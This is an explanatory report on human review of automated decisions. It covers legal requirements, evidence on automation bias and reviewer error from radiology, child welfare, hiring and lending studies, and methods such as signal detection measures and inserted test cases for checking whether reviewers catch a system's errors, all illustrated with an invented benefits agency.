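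| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard, override or reverse | Enough to interpret the output | Necessary competence and training | While the system is in use |
| California privacy rules | Power to make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | While making the decision |
| California SB 947 | A finding that the output is wrong prevents its use | The system's own data can be enough | No stated requirement | Before the employer acts on the output |
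| Arizona HB 2175 | Independent medical judgment | More than another source's recommendation | The insurer's medical director | Before the refusal |

The rules agree most about the reviewer's authority. The information requirement varies more, and it makes the largest difference to the claimant with the wrong wage record. An official who checks only the wage database could satisfy a rule like SB 947 and perhaps the ICO's draft, but not the Dutch guidance. None of the summaries or texts sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

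### Does the law reward a signature?

Critics argue that these rules give organisations a reason to add a human who changes nothing. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps the output of an otherwise automated process. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) applies the objection to SB 947. It cites a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer said that a system automatically generated warnings and dismissals for warehouse workers. Amazon responded to criticism by saying that supervisors could override the process, but that doesn't show how often they did.

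The benefits agency shows why it is tempting to have officials sign off decisions without reviewing them. Suppose the agency is in the UK, uses no sensitive data and must choose between three arrangements. Suppose also that reading a file takes 20 minutes, a careful official catches 80% of wrong flags, and one in ten flagged claimants asks for human intervention.

| Arrangement | Hours of review a year | Wrongful stops that remain | Position under the ICO's draft |
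|---|---|---|---|
| An official reads every file before payment stops | 1,667 | 700 | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| The system stops payments, and officials read a file if the claimant asks | 167 | 3,220 | Automated, with the required safeguards |
| An official signs each flag in two seconds, with no safeguards | About 3 | 3,500 | Automated, without the required safeguards |

Under the ICO's draft, a decision that a person only signs is still automated, so the agency owes claimants the safeguards and has failed to provide them. The ICO tells employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision or to provide all the safeguards. The SCHUFA ruling has a similar effect, since a lender's formal approval doesn't stop the score from counting as the decision.

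This reply is right about what the rules require, but the rules deter the agency only if someone is likely to notice a breach. The official's signature looks the same whether or not she read the file. The ICO found the problem in recruitment by examining how managers treated low-scoring candidates, which takes far more work than reading a policy. The ICO's draft asks organisations to record how the human was involved, and the AP wants them to monitor override rates. SB 947 makes employers prove their compliance, which gives them a reason to keep similar records.

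SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper investigation of a dismissal takes four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240. An employer facing only that penalty would save money by skipping the investigation unless the chance of enforcement was above 48% (240/500). A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent may be stronger. The Uber fine was much larger, but it came six years after the drivers complained.

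People also lose some protection when the human involvement is real. If an official at the UK agency reads a claimant's file properly and still gets the decision wrong, the claimant has no right under Article 22C to contest it or have another person review it. She has to rely on whatever other appeal the law provides. SB 947 avoids part of this problem because a dismissed worker receives a notice whether or not the human reviewer did the job well. The AI Act's duties also continue when a person makes the final decision.

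Rules that apply whether or not a person reviews the decision give organisations less reason to fake a review. But they also cover many ordinary uses of software in which a competent person really does decide. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, complained to the Guardian that going through "10 hoops" for each tool was unrealistic, according to SmarterArticles. Lawmakers could address her complaint by keeping the duties light, such as a short notice and a way to object, and applying them to every significant decision that relies mainly on a system's output.

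## How reviewers behave in experiments and at work

The rules on human involvement assume that a reviewer with enough authority and information will often reject a wrong output. Researchers have studied this with radiologists, child welfare staff, recruiters and bankers, and the results vary widely.

Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept its output without enough scrutiny. They then make errors of commission, by acting on a wrong output, or errors of omission, by overlooking a problem that the system didn't report. Algorithm aversion leads them to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

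In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where a right answer already exists and a person could in principle find it, whereas research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Checking whether a claimant at the invented benefits agency has undeclared earnings is a diagnostic task, so automation bias is probably the greater danger.

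### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

In the best-known medical experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

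*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience. The last column is a calculated average of the first two columns for the 40 later mammograms, weighted by the number of right (28) and wrong (12) suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
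| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones. The very experienced readers corrected nearly half of the errors but lost almost all of that gain by rejecting correct suggestions.

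Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that the researchers did not compare the results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused.

A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Since only nine people took part, one or two unusually careful people in the most experienced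 group could account for much of the difference between groups.

A system can also mislead reviewers by missing a problem. The AuntMinnie trade press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. Readers also looked at the images less often and for less time. Part of the problem was therefore that they looked less closely, which is different from seeing a tumour and then deferring to the AI.

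Language models might make automation bias worse because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. The mammography figures don't test it either, because a radiologist who sees a suggested category isn't reading an argument that could persuade them.

### Near-total agreement in public offices

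Records from real workplaces usually show how often staff depart from a system, but seldom whether they were right to do so.

Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm themselves or be violent. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings into the program, which returns a low, medium or high risk. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level fits. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that validators agree with the program's risk level in at least 95% of cases.

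This is not reassuring, because the program was often wrong. According to a 2014 official report, it rated only 57% of the people who did not reoffend as low-risk, and 77% of those who did as medium- or high-risk. An outside researcher found from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11 in 100 prisoners reoffended and that the program misjudged about 41 in 100. Validators change at most five ratings in 100, so they could correct no more than one in eight of those mistakes.

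That comparison is rough because the prison service has revised RisCanvi since 2014, partly to reduce false alarms, and because a medium rating can be reasonable for someone who never reoffends. A low override rate alone is also weak evidence that validators defer to the program, since they may have reached the same result without it. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, says it is about as accurate as human experts and usually more lenient than prison officials. If so, more overrides could keep people in prison longer without making anyone safer.

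*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study, is more critical of RisCanvi and of VioGén, a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. It argues that human oversight of such tools is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents. These can show that a procedure is badly designed, but not how often an official would have caught a mistake.

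Poland's profiling of the unemployed offers stronger evidence that reviewers deferred to an algorithm. According to Eticas Foundation, which keeps a register of public algorithms, each job seeker answered 24 questions and the system acted "almost entirely unilaterally". Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first of its three categories, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. An adviser who had just interviewed someone could easily know something that none of the fixed answers covered. Advisers still seldom changed the category, more likely because managers discouraged or banned overrides than because the advisers agreed with it.

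Police in Durham, England, began using a similar tool in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The EDPS reports that officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. This account comes from observers and does not include the number of wrong ratings officers accepted.

### Call workers who departed from wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers better evidence. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they could see a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from administrative records. The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared workers'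 decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores in 11,802 calls where workers had a choice.

Workers treated calls with the same displayed score differently, which suggests they were not following the screen blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and only about 30% of the others. The investigations support their judgment. Social workers later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

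The workers did less well when the score was too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate calls with inflated scores only in the highest range. At the top of the scale, the software labeled investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. They investigated 57% of the calls that had this label by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls that had it, so they were only moderately good at telling which labels to ignore.

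The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. The tool may not have caused the whole increase, because workers investigated these high-risk calls about equally often even when the fault made the displayed score much lower.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still open the original records, where the missing history was correct, and listen to the caller. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A benefits agency official who had years of experience with unscreened claims and could ring employers would be in a similar position, unlike one who joined last month and saw only the wage database.

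The study has limits. The recalculated score is itself only an estimate, so a "wrong" score here means one that differs from that estimate. Most of the errors were mild, and they were not randomly assigned. But the workers were making real decisions about children and didn't know they would be studied, conditions that a laboratory cannot reproduce.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A reviewer can do better than a system in some cases and worse in others, so what matters is the balance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

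The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ is the average performance of the combination, M₂ is the average it is compared with, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), and J is a slight correction for small samples. If accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.2 would mean the combination scored about two points lower.

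Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, an organisation would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

| Kind of experiment | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
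| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Reviewing a benefits claim, a job application or a scan belongs in the first row. One experiment in the collection illustrates the last two rows. The AI was 73% accurate in both of the experiment's tasks, and people used the same screen. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

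Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Some simple arithmetic also helps to explain the pattern. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

Review improves accuracy only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of the system's outputs that are right, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and d is the share of right outputs that they make wrong. The ratio c/d must exceed about 2.7 when the system is right 73% of the time, and 49 when it is right 98% of the time. In the 98% case, a reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors still lowers accuracy if they wrongly change more than about 1.6% of the right outputs.

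Participants in the bird experiment easily passed this test. They must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers, and more if they spoiled any right ones. The inexperienced radiologists failed it, because they corrected about 20% of wrong suggestions and spoiled about 20% of right ones. At the benefits agency, only 30% of flags are right, so an official could improve accuracy by cancelling flags at random. But the formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An agency that considers a wrongful stop worse than a missed overpayment could reasonably accept a reviewer who lowers accuracy a little.

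#### What newer experiments add

The 2024 collection contains mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as systems that write text, and found 1,955 results in 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results where researchers also tested AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

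The two collections share almost no experiments, so their agreement is useful evidence that newer AI has not removed the problem. However, the same team designed both analyses. In the newer one, AI agents carried out the search and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the 2026 collection, results were better against both benchmarks when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The 2024 collection included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The 2026 association does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits the arithmetic. If an official at the benefits agency rings employers while the system compares databases, the official adds information and has fewer chances to spoil a correct result.

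Both analyses may be slightly too pessimistic about combining people with AI. The experimenters learned whether the people or the AI did better only after measuring both. Picking the higher of two uncertain scores tends to overstate that option's true performance, which makes the combination look worse by comparison. An organisation also has to choose before it has these results. In many fields the law doesn't allow it to choose AI alone, so comparing the combination with people alone is more useful there.

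### Overseers who discriminate

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed arithmetic and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, then trained AI systems to predict how well each person did. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if their choices performed well.

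About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

| Support | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
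| Fair AI | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals did not follow either AI closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair one than the generic one. Even when one applicant had a much better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more on average than those without it. Those with the generic AI also adopted some of its discrimination.

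Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. Participants had stated before the experiment which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences affected their choices. But the effect was about the same size whether participants used either AI or none. The experiment therefore supports the claim that oversight leaves reviewers' own biases in place, but it doesn't show that having an AI to override makes those biases stronger.

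De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Allegheny County's call workers showed no such pattern, and the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children narrowed slightly.

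Selective overriding can create inequality while reducing total errors. Suppose half of the benefits agency's 3,500 wrong flags concern native speakers of the official language and half concern other people. If an official catches 80% of the wrong flags for native speakers and 40% for the others, 350 native speakers and 1,050 others still lose their payments. The review has prevented 2,100 wrongful stops, but a wrongly flagged person who isn't a native speaker is now three times as likely to lose their payments as one who is.

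After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals. These interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer advice on when to override. The volunteers may not be representative of the other 1,398, but their answers suggest that telling reviewers to "use judgment" will do little if the employer's norms favour the discrimination.

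### Anchoring, missed errors and lost skill

A reviewer who sees an answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers who study advice often measure its pull as

w = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is overpaid, then sees a system score of 80% and settles on 65%. Here w = 45/60, or 0.75, so the official has moved three-quarters of the way to the system's score. This is sensible if the system has better information, but not if both relied on the same faulty wage record. In normal use nobody can calculate w, because the official sees the score before forming a view.

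The eye-tracking results suggest a different mechanism, in which reviewers don't search properly because the system has flagged nothing. At the benefits agency, this would apply to an official who audits claims that the system passed as correct. Asking her to distrust the system's flags would not help, because these claims have none.

People may also search less carefully when errors are rare. Researchers usually need a high rate of errors or disease to get enough data, but that rate can change how participants behave. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, built a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, to study how the high rate affected radiologists reading with and without AI. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the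 later suggestions were wrong, which gave participants far more reason to stay suspicious than a radiologist whose AI is wrong once a month.

Trust can also build up over time. Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. People relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have built trust in the same way.

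This loss of vigilance could appear within an hour, while a loss of skill would take months or years. The experiments in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' collections provide almost no evidence about loss of skill, because they measure how people perform while using AI. The call workers in the Allegheny study knew how to judge a case without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether staff who started after 2016 would do as well. If newer staff wouldn't, a successful review could get worse as experienced people leave, even if the system and the procedure stay the same.

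### Explanations

Explanations are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, working with AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave explanations. This may be because newer systems give better explanations, or because the experiments with explanations differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as something to test in further experiments.

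Two of the studies described earlier also suggest that there is no simple answer to whether explanations help reviewers. The recruiters and bankers could see how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had affected an applicant's grade, and they still adopted the generic AI's preferences. The call workers in Allegheny County received a score with no explanation and corrected many errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records.

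Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that helps reconcile these findings. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task alone and people had a reason to check. A flag that reads "wage record from Hill Street Bakery, March" meets the first condition, because an official can check it by ringing the bakery. "High-risk earnings pattern" does not, because she would have to go through the whole file to check it.

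A few studies report clear benefits. One is *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, which involved four radiologists and 200 images of suspicious breast lesions that they had already classified twice without AI. With so few readers, the result is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has also suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test any of these measures. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older research that gives some support to accountability, but an organisation that punishes every missed error may teach reviewers to agree with the system.

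### Deciding first and forced reflection

If reviewers record a judgment before they see the system's output, that output can't anchor their first view. They may still give up a correct answer after seeing the output, but the organisation will have a record of the change. This remedy suits radiology, where a reader can examine every scan before turning on the AI.

Hiding the system's answer from reviewers is harder when the system chooses the cases. The benefits agency's officials review only flagged claims, so they know the answer before they open the file. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in claims that the system had passed. Adding 5,000 of these would make flagged and unflagged files equally common but double the review time from 1,667 to 3,333 hours a year. Adding 1,000 would take only 333 more hours, costing about $15,000 at $45 an hour, but five files in six would still be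 flagged, and officials would soon guess that most were.

Deciding before seeing the system's output doesn't give a reviewer the evidence she lacks. An official misled by the false wage record may even become more confident when she sees the flag, because it seems to confirm her view.

Forced reflection makes reviewers think before they can accept an output, for example by having them answer a question about the case or write down a reason. Spatola's comparison of direct answers with support for deliberation suggests that this could prevent reliance from building up. Direct answers are popular because they save time, and forced reflection gives up some of that saving. If officials at the agency spent two minutes writing a reason for each decision, it would take another 167 hours a year and cost about $7,500. Preventing just 19 wrongful stops that cost claimants $400 each would save claimants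 about as much.

The time these questions take is easier to predict than their benefit. After several hundred files, an official may paste the same sentence into every box. A question that requires a fact from outside the system, such as the name of the person she spoke to at the employer, is harder to answer without thinking. But such a question would work partly by making her gather better evidence, so an improvement would not prove that reflection itself had helped.

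The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends more than changes to the screen. It proposes giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, along with clear guidelines on when to override the system. Participants in the experiment had asked for both, but the researchers did not test whether either would have changed the participants' choices.

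### From the laboratory to the office

Reviewers corrected the most errors when they had information that the system lacked and enough skill to use it. The call workers had the caller and the original records, and the people who classified birds knew more than the AI. Reviewers did badly when the system was better at the task than they were, or when they had nothing to compare its answer with. Experience helped in both radiology studies, but even very experienced mammogram readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, either because it misled them or because they would have made the same mistake without it.

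These conditions can conflict. Organisations usually buy a system because it is faster or more accurate than their staff, but that is also when reviewers are most likely to make its results worse. HIIG, a German internet research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment matters most in ambiguous cases. Organisations can reasonably use scarce experts on these cases, but only if the system can identify them, and the EDPS warns against assuming that it can.

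The direction of these findings probably carries over to work better than their size does. Automation bias appeared with made-up suggestions in mammography and with marked scans in the aneurysm study, and the call workers showed that staff can resist it in a real job. But laboratory experiments can exaggerate errors, because participants usually have no patients at risk and no employer to satisfy, and many are new to the task. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online piecework sites benefited less from AI than other participants did. Experiments can also understate errors, because few participants have worked with the same reliable system for two years or have a manager pressing them to clear a queue.

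The benefits agency therefore can't assume that its officials will catch as large a share of wrong flags as the very experienced radiologists, who corrected 45% of wrong suggestions. It should be most cautious about its catch rate if the system improves. An official who wrongly cancels one correct flag in 20 does little damage when 30% of flags are correct. If that share rose to 98%, she would spoil about five decisions in every 100 flags and could correct at most two.

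## Measuring whether a review catches errors

The invented benefits agency has to measure how well its own officials review flags, because it can't learn this from results for radiologists or child welfare staff. In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS calls human oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To show that impact, an organisation needs to know the true answer for at least some cases.

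### The reviewer as a detector

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. They propose studying error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal (here, a wrong output) from noise.

| | The flag is wrong | The flag is right |
|---|---|---|
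| The official cancels it | Caught error | False override |
| The official approves it | Missed error | Correct approval |

The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong flags that the official cancels. The false override rate, F, is the share of right flags that she cancels.

The theory assumes that each file gives the official a stronger or weaker impression that the flag is wrong. Wrong flags give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. She cancels a flag when the impression passes her threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right flags make, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she can't tell them apart. Her threshold, c, is how much evidence she needs before she disagrees with the system. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

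d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Langer and colleagues apply the same method to unfair outputs but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Until the agency decides what makes a flag unfair, it can't count how many unfair flags its officials catch.

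### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose the agency tries out three officials, Ruth, Tom and Priya, and each reviews the same 5,000 flags, of which 3,500 are wrong. Tom cancels 45% of the 5,000 flags at random.

| Official | Wrong flags cancelled | Right flags cancelled | Override rate | Wrongful stops that remain | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2,100 (60%) | 150 (10%) | 45% | 1,400 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
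| Tom | 1,575 (45%) | 675 (45%) | 45% | 1,925 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Priya | 2,800 (80%) | 366 (24%) | 63% | 700 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

Ruth and Tom both make 2,250 overrides. A manager who saw only that number couldn't tell that Ruth reads the files and Tom doesn't.

Priya is no better than Ruth at telling wrong flags from right ones, but she needs less evidence to cancel. If the agency wants Ruth to catch more errors, it could tell her she may cancel doubtful flags. That would not help Tom, who needs to start reading the files. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, makes the same distinction. Accuracy can change because a checker has become better at spotting errors or because it has become more suspicious, and the two call for opposite changes in design.

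The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for payoffs. An official should cancel a flag when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong flag as from a right one, where

β = (right flags / wrong flags) × (harm of a false override / harm of a missed error).

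If both kinds of mistake cost $450, β is 1,500/3,500, or 0.43. Ruth should then cancel even some flags that the evidence slightly supports, because most flags are wrong to begin with. At the best threshold for her sensitivity, she would catch about 91% of wrong flags and cancel about 41% of right ones. This would be the better policy here, even though cancelling that many right flags looks careless, because her total mistakes would fall from 1,550 to about 950.

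A system's design can change people's thresholds, meaning how much evidence they need before giving an answer, without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Those who only explored the evidence kept about the same threshold as those without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their thresholds were no different.

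That experiment measured the threshold for finding a theme, not for disagreeing with an AI. The equivalent at the agency would be an official who starts to need less evidence to conclude that a claimant was overpaid. She could make more wrongful stops and miss fewer overpayments while her overall accuracy stayed the same.

### When d′ gives the wrong answer

The formula for d′ assumes that reviewers' impressions vary as much for wrong flags as for right ones. This may not be true at the agency, because a wage record with the wrong name is easy to spot, while an error in irregular earnings is hard to spot.

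Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found this problem among airport security officers. They told 31 officers to decide normally on some X-ray images and to reject bags more readily on others. The officers' d′ fell when they rejected more bags, though only their instructions had changed. A second experiment, in which 124 officers rated their confidence, also suggested unequal variation. One likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others.

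An alternative measure allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the variation among cases without an error divided by the variation among cases with one. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. In the baggage experiments, s was about 0.5 to 0.6. With s = 0.5, Ruth's dₐ is 1.1 and Priya's is 1.5, so Priya would be the better detector after all.

Sterchi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at the two raw rates first. If one official catches more errors and makes fewer false overrides than another, she is better by any of these measures. Estimating sensitivity matters mainly when both rates are higher for the same person, as they are for Priya. In that case they recommend calculating it with s at both 0.5 and 1. They studied only baggage screening, so the agency would have to find out which value of s suits its own files.

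### Inserting cases with known errors

The most direct test is to put files with known answers into the officials' normal queue. If the officials catch 60 of 100 inserted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 69%. For one official who catches six of ten, the interval is much wider, from about 31% to 83%. With a hundred errors spread over ten officials, the agency would therefore learn something about the whole office but very little about any one official.

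The agency should also insert some right flags. Otherwise an official who cancelled everything would get a perfect score.

The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for inserted errors being easier to catch than real ones. An official who catches 90% of simple errors but only 69% of all errors, because irregular earnings are harder to check, would score 90% if the agency inserted only simple errors.

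Realistic test files are also hard to make. An official who rings the employer named in an invented file will find that nobody there has heard of the claimant. The agency could reuse old cases it has since resolved, or arrange for someone to answer the phone. Otherwise, the most thorough officials will recognise the test files, unlike those who work only from the screen.

#### Test images in airport baggage screening

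Airports have used inserted errors for years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. The system records whether the screener notices it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied the test images at a European airport where screeners found 88% of them. They asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate how realistic 600 images were. Based on their ratings, 34% of the airport's test images were unrealistic. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Among images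 of loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

The researchers think unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more test images also do better on a separate certification test. An agency could likewise use inserted errors to identify which officials need training, even if it couldn't trust the catch rate.

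Test images also change the behaviour they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the images are partly meant to make them less rare. The images also give screeners regular feedback. This is good for security, but the score comes from screeners who see many more threats than they would without the test. At the benefits agency, 100 extra errors would hardly be noticeable among the existing 3,500. If only 100 of its 5,000 flags were wrong, 100 extra errors would double the total, and officials might become more alert. The agency could keep that benefit by inserting errors permanently, but it should not assume that the measured catch rate would last if it stopped.

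The results also depend on who runs the tests. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its screeners. Managers check each screener's test-image results monthly and assign more training to those who score below a secret target. Local role players try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year, and a separate team runs its own covert tests.

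TSA concluded that the pass rates from one covert testing programme that used role players were unreliable. According to GAO, an independent contractor's tests indicated that the rates probably overstated how well screeners did. Insiders can also be stricter than outsiders. When TSA staff took over the marking of annual certification tests from a contractor in 2010, fewer screeners passed on their first attempt. TSA officials said that their own staff had marked less flexibly. GAO (2016) also found that TSA's national data on test-image results were incomplete because some airports had not submitted theirs, partly due to incompatible software.

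### Having a second person decide blind

An agency can give the same file to a second official who doesn't know what the first one decided. Comparing their decisions takes less work than establishing the truth about every file, but agreement is a poor measure of quality. Two officials who approve everything always agree, while two who are as good as Ruth and make their mistakes independently agree on only 61% of flags.

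If two officials like Ruth each decided the same 200 flags, they would disagree on about 78, and someone could settle those by gathering better evidence. But they would also both approve about 22 wrong flags, which the agency would miss if it looked only at disagreements. They would both approve more wrong flags if they relied on the same faulty wage database. The agency should therefore also investigate a random sample of the files on which they agree.

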